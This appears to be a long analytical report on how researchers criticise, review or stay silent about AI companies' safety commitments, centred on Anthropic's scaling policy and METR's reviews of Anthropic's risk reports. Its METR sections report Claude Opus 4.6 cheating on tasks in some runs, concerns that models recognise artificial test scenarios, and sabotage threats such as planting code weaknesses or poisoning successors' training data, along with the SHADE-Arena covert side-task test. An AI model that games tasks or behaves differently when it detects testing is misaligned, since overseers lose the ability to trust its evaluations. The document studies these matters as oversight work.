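Gray's warning distinguishes a policy from the company behind it. A critic can criticise the text of a commitment, the company's compliance with it, or the company's trustworthiness, and each criticism needs different evidence. Campos mostly criticised the text, so anyone can check those criticisms against the document. Even Christiano had asked for such criticism in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*.

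Critics who accuse a company of non-compliance have to show what it had promised, in the version then in force, and what it did. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its ASL-4 evaluations before it trained ASL-3 models. In May 2025 *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reported that the company was treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. Someone at Anthropic replied that the current policy did state thresholds for ASL-4. The article then narrowed its complaint to say that the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023.

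But Anthropic had dropped the 2023 promise the previous October, so by May it was not breaking any rule in force. The better complaint was that Anthropic had, according to Samin, left the change out of both the announcement and the change log for that version. A company spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, and pointed out that the board had to approve revisions.

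Criticising a company's trustworthiness means predicting what it will do when keeping a promise becomes expensive. Samin's evidence was of mixed quality. He reported that two early investors left talks with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believing that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released a model that, by the company's own account, pushed that frontier. Some employees said that holding back had been a priority for a time but never a formal policy. Outsiders who have only recollections of private conversations cannot tell a broken promise from a misunderstanding.

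Habryka's evidence about Anthropic's severance agreements was firmer. Some of them barred departing staff from criticising the company and from revealing that they had agreed to this. After Habryka made this public in 2024, McCandlish said that the company was removing the terms and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, said that his had very explicitly forbidden him to discuss it. His first-hand account bears directly on how much criticism outsiders get to hear.

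Samin argued from these and other cases that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, they would change their minds in various directions, but their changes kept moving towards ordinary commercial behaviour. The argument is reasonable, but supporting it requires a complete list of changes, including any that made the company stricter, and Samin had collected the damaging ones. Competition would also push an honest company towards ordinary commercial behaviour.

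A company may have been wrong to make a promise even if it is right to abandon it. In the 2026 dispute over version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped several earlier commitments, the piece *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company must be held accountable for promises it was bound to break. It quotes Habryka, who thought the old policy had been "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic should never have published it.

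### One clause, criticised twice

The clause that Habryka challenged shows the difference between criticising a text and criticising compliance. In version 2.2 of its RSP, from May 2025, Anthropic promised that its ASL-3 models would be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal their weights. The promise covered corporate espionage teams but excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic did not say who counted as an insider.

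A researcher could criticise the text like this:

> Version 2.2 promises protection against corporate espionage teams but excludes insiders with access to certain systems. It is unclear whether an employee of a cloud company that hosts the model is an insider. Anthropic should define "insider" and say roughly how many people the exclusion covers.

An outside critic needs the dated text, two plausible readings of it, and a reason why the difference matters. Habryka had all three, and he made his case about the text without any confidential information. He had taken "insiders" to mean people working at Anthropic, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom would have the relevant access. If the word also covered the cloud companies' staff, he thought the exclusion might apply to 2,000 or 3,000 people. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, read the word more broadly, citing an American government definition, but rejected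 the larger figure because he had in mind only people with authorised access to the weights themselves. The policy referred to access to systems, and Karnofsky said he had asked around and still did not know why. He promised to push for a clarification.

A criticism of compliance has to go further:

As of November 2025, Anthropic runs models covered by this clause in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On the ordinary reading of the clause, Anthropic promised to withstand attackers that include espionage teams at those companies. It has published no evidence that it could withstand such a team with an executive's backing. An independent assessment that included those data centres could determine whether it can.

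To do this, she needs to know which reading applies, which models the clause covers, where their weights are, what protections are in place and whether they would hold. Habryka inferred the locations from the regions where cloud companies offered Claude. He relied on general knowledge of data-centre security, and on a paper in which Anthropic recommended stronger measures, to assess the protections. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments without exception, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Another commenter cited an outside review that found no gaps in Amazon's system for keeping its own staff away from customers' data.

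None of this tested Anthropic's actual arrangements. Habryka put "probably" in his title but wrote in the body that Anthropic was in violation. His evidence supports the weaker claim that Anthropic had not publicly shown it was complying. The question remains relevant because, according to GovAI, version 3.0 commits Anthropic to keep ASL-3 protections, including security controls, at its chemical and biological weapons thresholds whatever its competitors do.

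### Objections and answers

Karnofsky had objected that opposing an improvement because people might think it sufficient hinders the improvement itself. A supporter of RSPs made a related argument in a comment on Campos's post, writing that everyone agreed the policies were insufficient, so Campos had spent most of his effort on a point nobody disputed. The supporter thought the important question was whether adopting the policies now would make stronger regulation easier or harder to get later, and expected AI's growing economic importance to bring many more chances to legislate.

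Campos expected much less time. He knew of no industry in which a weak voluntary framework had improved substantially within five years. Aviation had taken decades and "crashes after crashes". Karnofsky answered that a single company can revise its policy much faster than an industry can revise a standard. Anthropic did so, although its revisions removed promises as well as adding them. Laws did follow, so the supporter had been right to expect further chances. But those laws built partly on policies like Anthropic's, as Campos had feared.

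Another critic rejected the choice between RSPs and nothing because the critics were asking for something else. That answer is weaker if the alternative is unlikely to be adopted. But a company could have met most of Campos's requests by changing the name, adding the disclaimer and allowing an independent estimate of the risk, while keeping every protection in its policy. The objection that the alternative to RSPs is nothing is stronger against critics who want a company to withdraw its policy or officials to ignore it.

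Critics who attack every company equally give none of them a reason to do better than its rivals. Soares's ranking is one answer to this, and Samin also wrote that the other frontier companies were worse than Anthropic. Ranking doesn't fully solve the problem, because a company that makes more detailed promises gives critics more to check. In his exchange with Habryka, Karnofsky said he was coming to think that so much detail in an RSP was a bad idea. His stated reason was that nobody could know in advance which measures would matter most, but a company that wanted to avoid embarrassment would also want less detail.

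Habryka had long considered Anthropic's security commitments unrealistically ambitious, and would have accepted a plain statement that the company was not trying to stop its largest American competitors from stealing a model. A critic who takes this position has to give a company credit when it replaces an impressive promise with an accurate one. Otherwise the company learns to promise less and gains nothing by being honest about it.

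The last objection is that outsiders lack the facts. Campos's principle partly answers this, since a developer that asks the public to bear a risk should have to produce the evidence. A critic can also give the company a chance to correct her. Habryka sent Anthropic roughly the same argument a month or two before he published it, and later added a note about Clinton's reply near the top of his post. But secrecy does not prove a violation, and some security details have to stay secret. A researcher who advises the company may know whether the charge is true and be unable to say so. She can still criticise the public text, as long as she argues from wording everyone can read.

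## The case for silence and neutral reporting

Endorsers and critics both assume that researchers should tell the public what they think of a commitment. Many researchers never do, and people tend to call them all silent even though they may be doing quite different things. One may say nothing to anyone, another may send the company detailed objections in private, and a third may publish detailed findings about the company's models without saying whether the company deserves praise or blame. There is a reasonable case for each approach, and the public learns something different from each.

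### Saying nothing

The simplest reason for a researcher to say nothing about a policy is that she has not studied it. Her opinion would add no information, but a reporter may quote it anyway because of her position. Even a lukewarm comment lets the company tell people that an independent expert has looked at the text. She may also prefer to wait, because a company's conduct over the next year will reveal more about a promise than its wording does. A first-day verdict is also hard to take back. METR found this when its corrected post on RSPs failed to replace every copy of the original.

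Other people stay quiet for tactical reasons. In *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabe (2023), writing from the AI company Conjecture, described reasoning they had heard from many people in AI safety. These people would like progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) to stop, but they think this is infeasible, so they argue for something more modest. They expect officials to take them less seriously on the modest proposal if they also say what they really want, so they keep that to themselves while avoiding outright lies.

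Leahy and Gabe set out this reasoning to attack it, but some of their readers defended it. One, who worked in animal advocacy, thought no social movement would have made progress without compromising and starting from the views people already held.

The tactical argument for silence depends on a prediction that the researcher's influence will do more good than speaking openly would. Outsiders can't check that prediction, and she has a personal interest in believing it. A researcher who stays quiet because she hasn't read the policy can justify her silence more easily, since she doesn't need to make any such prediction.

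### Advising in private

Private advice can improve a document before anyone relies on it. The company can also give the adviser facts it would not publish, which saves her from pressing mistaken objections. Outsiders rarely see these exchanges, but METR described those it had with Anthropic while reviewing the company's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that METR asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points. METR dropped three objections and reduced the severity of a fourth because of what Anthropic told it privately. The fourth concerned Anthropic's scan of the model's training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power. Anthropic revealed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those and found them no more worrying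 than the rest.

Anthropic had reported results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. The company told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model would probably do worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected errors.

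A private adviser would have learned the same things and told only Anthropic. The company could have corrected its report, and readers would have had a better document without knowing what had been wrong with the draft or which objections the company had rejected. Anthropic could also have truthfully told them that outside experts had reviewed it. Private advice is therefore a good way to fix mistakes, but it gives the public no way to hold a company to advice it ignored.

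### Explaining without persuading

METR has chosen to publish findings and leave most of the persuading to others. Its leader, Beth Barnes, explained why in a February 2026 LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's RSP 3.0. Oliver Habryka had written there that the effort spent on conditional commitments had been a huge waste of resources, and that he was confused about how METR now expected to make a difference.

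Barnes answered that METR wants to keep an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise. It tries to keep assessing how dangerous current and near-future AI systems are, and to do the research that future assessments will need. She said it should be "boring and neutral and straightforward" and "aim to explain not persuade". She thought the world needed an expert organisation with as few conflicts of interest as possible to advise people and counterbalance the companies.

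She gave some examples of how this might help. Politicians may at some point become much more willing to act, and METR could then help them respond with better information. Independent reviewers may find problems that a company has missed. They may also make it more likely that companies share incidents in which a model misbehaves, and that somebody analyses them properly. She believed METR had always taken this approach, but admitted that her memory was not great and that she might once have emphasised conditional commitments more.

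People who disagree about policy can all use a neutral measurement. Someone who wants a global pause and someone who opposes all regulation can both look at the same test results without having to ask whether METR chose them to support a campaign. The disadvantage is that most people need help to understand such results, and the developer has a large communications staff ready to explain them.

METR still expresses opinions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) argued that the whole industry should adopt regular third-party assessments of the risks from developers' own use of AI. Habryka also gave its staff credit for calling more directly for regulation. METR is neutral mainly in that it judges companies' claims one at a time, without saying whether the company as a whole is responsible. Its list of work, *Featured Research*, marks items as a "Partnership" or as having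 "No company involvement", so readers can see where METR depended on a developer's cooperation.

### The review of the sabotage report

When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It used "sabotage" to mean actions an AI system takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or poisoning the data used to train its successors. Anthropic examined eight ways Opus 4.6 might do this and concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible".

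METR started its review on 11 February 2026. It saw the full report, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and a draft of a review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. METR broadly accepted the redactions and wrote that the hidden text had little influence on its conclusions.

For each major claim, METR rated whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly and whether the reasoning supported the claim. It then said separately whether it agreed, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion. It had no serious complaint about how clearly Anthropic had presented the evidence. These were its other ratings for the main conclusion and the four general claims behind it, with the changes it made after Anthropic revised the report:

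| Claim | Reasoning, 11 February version | Agreement, 11 February version | Change for the 3 March version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree | None |
| Current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly agree | Reasoning sufficient; agree |
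| The company's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree | None |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain | None |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under present safeguards | Significant issues | Agree | None |

The uncertainty about hidden goals came from evaluation awareness, meaning that a model detects it is being tested. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, including some that tempted the model to misbehave. METR expected that models could recognise that these scenarios were artificial, so good behaviour in them proved little unless Anthropic also studied how often models did so and how it affected their behaviour.

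METR had also seen misbehaviour itself. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5. It warned that it had run the two models on different infrastructure and checked them for cheating in different ways. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR did not think this showed that the model had coherent dangerous goals, but it suspected that the assessment had missed other misbehaviour.

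METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do unaided. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR did not think such a survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities, and believed it was still possible to design tests that would.

METR nevertheless agreed with the main conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement in March therefore doesn't imply that Anthropic had shown the release to be safe beforehand, though a reader who saw only the word "agree" might think so.

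METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. METR's updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drops two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had assumed dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it, although such goals could also arise at other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic had not said clearly enough what capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

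Both major disagreements remained. Most of the objections that METR withdrew had been about unclear claims or gaps in the argument, which Anthropic could fix by rewriting. Anthropic would have needed new experiments to answer the larger objections.

### The review of the section on automated research

METR was more critical two months later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated as "very low" the risk that the company's models might automate research and development (R&D) and dangerously speed up a field, especially AI research. The evidence was again mainly the survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy.

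METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on additional internal documents, including the survey questions, and METR found problems with those questions. The most important one asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic therefore could not have distinguished sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% from sixteen who thought it impossible.

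The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and labelled the key table as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave answers that implied more risk, and the company contacted them individually to clarify. METR saw no reason to think that anyone had pressed them hard, but it had received only summaries of these conversations. METR's earlier research on software developers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

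METR also disputed that the conclusion followed from the survey. A model that cannot fully automate AI research might still run all the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. That alone could speed up progress enormously.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field, rather than on Anthropic's argument. METR (2026) wrote that it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's original report to go on. This is a serious criticism even though METR agreed with Anthropic, because it means that Anthropic's evidence did not justify its conclusion.

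The correspondence also showed that Anthropic was wrong to write that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, because one of the five people it contacted had never directly answered the question. METR had made a version of the same mistake in its March review, which stated that all five had changed their answers. A neutral reviewer depends on what the company supplies, and METR discovered the error only because it returned to the survey and asked for more information.

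### Why METR published two versions

METR published an original and an updated review each time. The updated reviews covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public reports, and METR promised another review if the published changes affected its opinion. It told readers to use the originals, explaining in March that the original represented its review of the report "as originally received" (METR, 2026).

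The May reviews show why this matters. In the original, METR listed the miscounted survey answer as a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. In the updated version, METR wrote that it had no issues with the presentation, because it assumed that Anthropic would correct the count. METR explained this assumption in a footnote and reproduced the original objection in an appendix, but a reader who skipped both could conclude that Anthropic had described the survey accurately from the start. The original review mentions the miscount in its summary, where readers are more likely to see it.

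Publishing both gives the developer a reason to be careful the first time and some credit for making corrections. Developers can also record their side of a disagreement. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that Anthropic's team largely agreed with the reviewers of an earlier report but did not endorse every concern. The team chose to publish rather than wait for everyone to agree.

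METR did not say in either of its 2026 reviews whether Anthropic can be trusted to assess its own models, which an official or a job applicant might want to know. Readers have to work that out from the ratings. Anthropic could also quote METR's agreement and leave out the criticism. METR made this harder in May by writing, in a single sentence of its summary, that it agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

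### "The loudest silence"

Leahy and Gabe would not have accepted that silence is neutral. They argued that hiding your beliefs is lying if it predictably leads people to believe false things, whatever your intentions. They thought many people in AI safety believed that a saner world would already have stopped progress towards AGI, but were much more vocal about supporting RSPs.

Leahy and Gabe said this had done them practical harm. When they argued for a stop, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. They singled out Paul Christiano, whose ideas had shaped RSPs, as "the loudest silence", and wrote that others were using his work to make scaling look safe. They added that anyone could prove them wrong by stating their own view in public.

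Christiano did so the same day. A commenter quoted the passage on a global pause from his new post but did not blame Leahy and Gabe, who could not have known about it. Christiano's statement was milder than the one they wanted, because he thought such a pause could reduce risk but would also have significant drawbacks. But he could no longer fairly be called silent, and he did not have to withdraw his support for RSPs to make the statement.

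Other readers objected to the word "lying". One argued that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can ask for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as she doesn't hide her preference for $20 when the subject comes up. Another asked whether most people at the organisations concerned believed that progress should stop. If they didn't, a rule that everyone must say so would make honest disagreement look like a cover-up.

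A further comment was about a case in which someone had asked directly. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator reminded Sam Altman of OpenAI that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and then turned to jobs. Altman also talked about jobs. After another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was, Altman spoke of causing "significant harm to the world". The commenter considered Altman's testimony a lie of omission.

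Altman runs a developer, but the example is useful for outside researchers too. Nobody can volunteer every belief they hold, so omitting one is often innocent. The omission is much harder to defend when an official has asked about that belief, or when the researcher knows that people are citing her in support of something she doesn't believe. Leahy and Gabe's charge is strongest in those situations and weak against someone with no settled view.

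### What an audience can infer from silence

Whether silence misleads people depends on what they think would have made the researcher speak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks a new commitment has a 40% chance of being sound. She knows a certain researcher has read it, and expects the researcher to stay uncritical 90% of the time if the commitment is sound and 20% of the time if it is weak.

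Out of 100 such commitments, 40 would be sound and the researcher would stay quiet about 36 of them. She would also stay quiet about 12 of the 60 weak ones. Of the 48 commitments that she does not criticise, 36 are sound, so her silence should raise the official's estimate from 40% to 75%:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

Now suppose that a contract, or fear of losing access, makes the researcher 90% likely to stay quiet either way. She is then silent about 36 sound commitments and 54 weak ones, so the official's estimate should stay at 40%. If the official doesn't know about the contract, he will still estimate 75%, and the researcher's silence will have misled him.

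| What the official believes about the researcher | Silent about sound commitments (of 40) | Silent about weak commitments (of 60) | Chance that an uncriticised commitment is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to criticise | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| Unable to criticise | 36 | 54 | 40% |
| Equally likely to be free or unable | 36 | 33 | 52% |

The error grows when several researchers are silent. If two of them were free to speak and judged independently, their joint silence would justify an estimate of about 93%, but if both had signed the same contract, the right estimate would still be 40%. An official who notices that no expert has objected may therefore be far too confident, and the experts closest to the company are the most likely to be under contract.

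Silence is just as uninformative when nobody has done a review. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so. Because the trust never appointed a reviewer, the lack of a critical review from one is not evidence that the report was sound.

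A researcher can correct the official's mistake without giving an opinion of the commitment. If she says that her contract prevents her from commenting, the estimate goes back to 40%. METR had a similar arrangement for its 2026 reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it allowed METR to say throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. A researcher who is under no contract but fears losing her access is in a harder position, because explaining her silence would itself be a criticism of the company.

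## Whether early praise became legitimacy: the record of Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP) is old enough for us to examine the fear that early outside praise would give the company legitimacy and lead people to stop asking for further checks. By 2026 there was good evidence that many people had trusted the policy more than its text justified. It is much harder to show that outside endorsers caused this, because some of Anthropic's own staff made stronger claims for the policy than the endorsers did.

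### How the promise to pause changed

In version 1.0 of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its rules implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to protect them. Under an escape clause that GovAI describes as narrow, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it.

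Anthropic widened the clause in version 2.0, in October 2024. The change allowed the company to lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the US government to regulate. GovAI and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quote the clause in different words, but both versions include these terms. In Mowshowitz's version, the competitor's actions also had to pose a serious risk to the world. The clause had previously applied only to a bad actor on the verge of causing a catastrophe, but either version of the new wording could cover an ordinary company that was less careful than Anthropic had promised to be.

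The same revision softened the conditions that could lead to a pause. Anthropic had originally relied on tests specified in advance. According to the policy's changelog, version 2.0 instead required an argument that a model was still far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter protections, and would instead respond to that ability with more testing.

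These changes may have been sensible, but they matter for anyone who had endorsed version 1.0. Paul Christiano had praised that version's concrete test results and its promise to define ASL-4 in advance. Anthropic abandoned both within about thirteen months, so his praise no longer described the policy in force.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause:

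| Version | What Anthropic promised if protections were not ready | When it could do less |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To pause scaling or delay deployment | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | If another developer reached a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
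| 3.0 (February 2026) | To delay highly capable models if it has a significant lead, or if all relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own are safe | In other situations there is no promise to delay |

Anthropic used to start from strict protections and could relax them if competitors did not match them. As GovAI explains, Anthropic now starts from a lower level and adds stricter protections if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing protections, and the main losses were in promises about future models. For example, security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights went from a promise to a recommendation for the whole industry.

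Anthropic must still explain itself if it decides that the risk from AI systems like its own is high but goes ahead partly because competitors pose the same risk. In a Risk Report, it must compare its models and protections with those of competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Readers can therefore still learn that Anthropic is proceeding despite a high risk, but only after Anthropic itself has judged the risk to be high.

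The announcement came a day after the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a deadline to drop certain safeguards or risk losing a $200 million contract. Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic* cites a source who said the two were unrelated. An account by Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, supports that. He said early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025. But it also means Anthropic had been considering the change for more than a year while outsiders still relied on the old policy.

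### What people thought Anthropic had promised

The press treated the promise to pause as central to the policy. According to the summary reproduced in Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), TIME reported that Anthropic was dropping its "central pledge". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old rule as a binary trigger that would stop training unless the company could be certain of safety. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* described the old commitment as one "to essentially down tools".

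These descriptions make the policy sound firmer than it was, since none of them accounts for its escape clause. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that he did not think the company was making a U-turn. But according to Mint, the company told Business Insider that it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause.

People who followed AI safety closely had a similar impression, and many had got it from Anthropic's staff. Oliver Habryka said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not secure their models against state-backed hackers. These are his recollections of private conversations, but he also had a public example.

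In 2023, someone complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic answered that the conditions "are very clear" and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". After version 3.0 came out, he said he had claimed only that the policy stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka replied that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time.

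Hubinger's defence is consistent with his exact words. But the person he was answering wanted to know whether and when Anthropic would stop, and his answer didn't suggest that the company might rewrite the conditions before it reached them.

Thomas thought Habryka had chosen a bad example but accepted the wider criticism. He wrote that much of version 1.0, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 reflects. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself among the employees who had acted poorly. His admission is strong evidence because he had reason to defend the company.

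It is less clear what people did because of this impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary promises while governments were considering stricter rules. He also thought it plausible that the commitments had helped the company raise money. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Thomas said he expected that the commitments had sometimes been used to dismiss critics. He agreed that the RSP had played some part in recruitment, though a smaller one than talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. He disputed the charge about regulation and would not discuss fundraising.

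The forum user aysja wrote that many people had relied on the promise, some of them when choosing careers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, guessed that such claims were at least partly true, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had acted on it. It is reasonable to ask for that evidence, but job offers and conversations at parties leave few public records, so the lack of documented cases does not show that there were few.

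Anthropic's text and its employees' claims seem to have given the policy most of its legitimacy with this audience. Habryka thought that the impression senior staff gave had earned them "social license" to work at Anthropic and eased the pressure on them, which is close to what legitimacy means here. Outside endorsement may have helped, but METR's post had recommended an escape clause, so a careful reader of METR should have been less surprised in 2026 than someone who had listened to Anthropic's staff. Hubinger's influence is impossible to classify as internal or external, because he was an employee and also wrote one of the best-known endorsements.

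### What other companies and legislators copied

GovAI counted 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. It reported that many had modelled theirs on Anthropic's, so the content of the policy mattered. Companies also had a reason to copy it whatever outside researchers thought of it, because copying was easier than writing their own.

Amodei (2026) offers an explanation that depends more on reputation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. If this happened with RSPs, outside endorsers might have helped by persuading recruits that the policy was worth having. But Amodei calls the practice "X" and doesn't say whether it was ever the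 RSP.

Governments also pushed companies to write such policies, as the British government did before its 2023 summit. A company that wrote one may have been copying Anthropic, answering an official request, following METR's advice or doing all three, and the dates of the frameworks alone don't show which. The effect of METR's praise is even harder to isolate because METR also helped design the idea.

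Legislators in California, New York and the EU also drew on these frameworks. Karnofsky observed that much of the most promising regulation consisted of a requirement to have something like an RSP. But he did not think legislators had come close to requiring particular ambitious protections, or a pause under stated conditions. They had adopted the practice of writing and publishing a safety policy, but not the promise to stop that had attracted many supporters to RSPs.

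Karnofsky's explanation was that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. If he is right, legislators would care more about what company policies contain, and how they have worked in practice, than about what endorsers had said. An endorser who calls a policy "practice" for regulation should also expect legislators to adopt the parts that companies have found bearable.

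The laws are evidence against the simplest fear about legitimacy, since officials who thought Anthropic's conduct needed no further check would not have passed them. The critics' subtler fear, that voluntary policies would make the laws weaker, is harder to test. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this had happened. Thomas replied that the aim had been to turn conditional promises into law by showing that they worked, and that the effort failed partly because political will had changed and other companies had adopted little of substance. He also thought companies had found it very hard to specify precise thresholds years ahead. Nobody can observe which laws governments would have passed without RSPs, and neither man offered evidence that RSPs had weakened or strengthened a particular bill.

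### Karnofsky's account of what RSPs were for

Karnofsky's explanation of version 3.0, published the day it was released, is the most detailed account by anyone who worked on RSPs from the beginning. He had a large stake in how people judged the new version, because he worked at Anthropic, had family ties there, had pushed for the change for about a year, and said he took significant responsibility for it.

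He listed three original aims for RSPs: to make companies work urgently on protections, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A substantial unilateral pause was not among them, but he conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

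Critics quoted his earlier writings against him. In 2023 he had called RSPs a chance for wide agreement on pausing under certain conditions. In a 2024 report on if-then commitments he described a promise by companies that "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development" until protections are ready. One critic thought it would be strange to read this as a promise to delay only if everyone else did.

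But a reply to this critic quoted a later passage of the same report, in which Karnofsky suggested that companies could stop following such promises if a competitor that ignored them was "close to building more capable models than ours". Karnofsky also defended his 2023 post, which had emphasised agreement leading to regulation. He argued that someone hoping mainly for a voluntary pause would have said that RSPs made one more likely.

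Karnofsky has the stronger argument. His earlier texts do support a conditional pause, but they generally presented regulation as the way to get one. Habryka, one of the policy's harshest critics, said that Karnofsky, unlike other employees, had been clear and consistent with him over the years. Thomas said much the same. But a reader in 2023 would have seen Karnofsky's cautious statements alongside much firmer ones from Anthropic's staff.

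Karnofsky also explained why he had helped propose goals that Anthropic later found it could not meet. He had assumed that companies knew better than he did what was achievable and would push back on anything that wasn't. He had doubted from the start that anyone could protect model weights from states if powerful AI arrived soon. He still thought it good to agree that such protection was desirable, start working towards it, and "figure something out" if AI arrived quickly and no regulation had followed.

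This admission counts against early endorsement. The outside adviser was relying on the companies to judge feasibility, and the public may well have assumed that the adviser had checked it. Anyone deciding in 2023 how much to trust the promise to pause would have wanted to know about that doubt.

By 2026 Karnofsky thought the old policy was doing harm inside Anthropic. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the next thresholds within two years. He believed that meeting the associated security standard in that time would have meant pausing, perhaps for years, or working so cautiously that the effect was similar. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable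 judgements. aysja was not persuaded that removing the promise was the answer, and thought the new policy was even less safe.

His other reason is that tests can leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping people to build weapons was low. More than nine months later, even after a well-funded randomised trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky called this the "grey zone" and expected companies to stay in it for a long time. He feared that a company that paused there would seem to be raising a false alarm.

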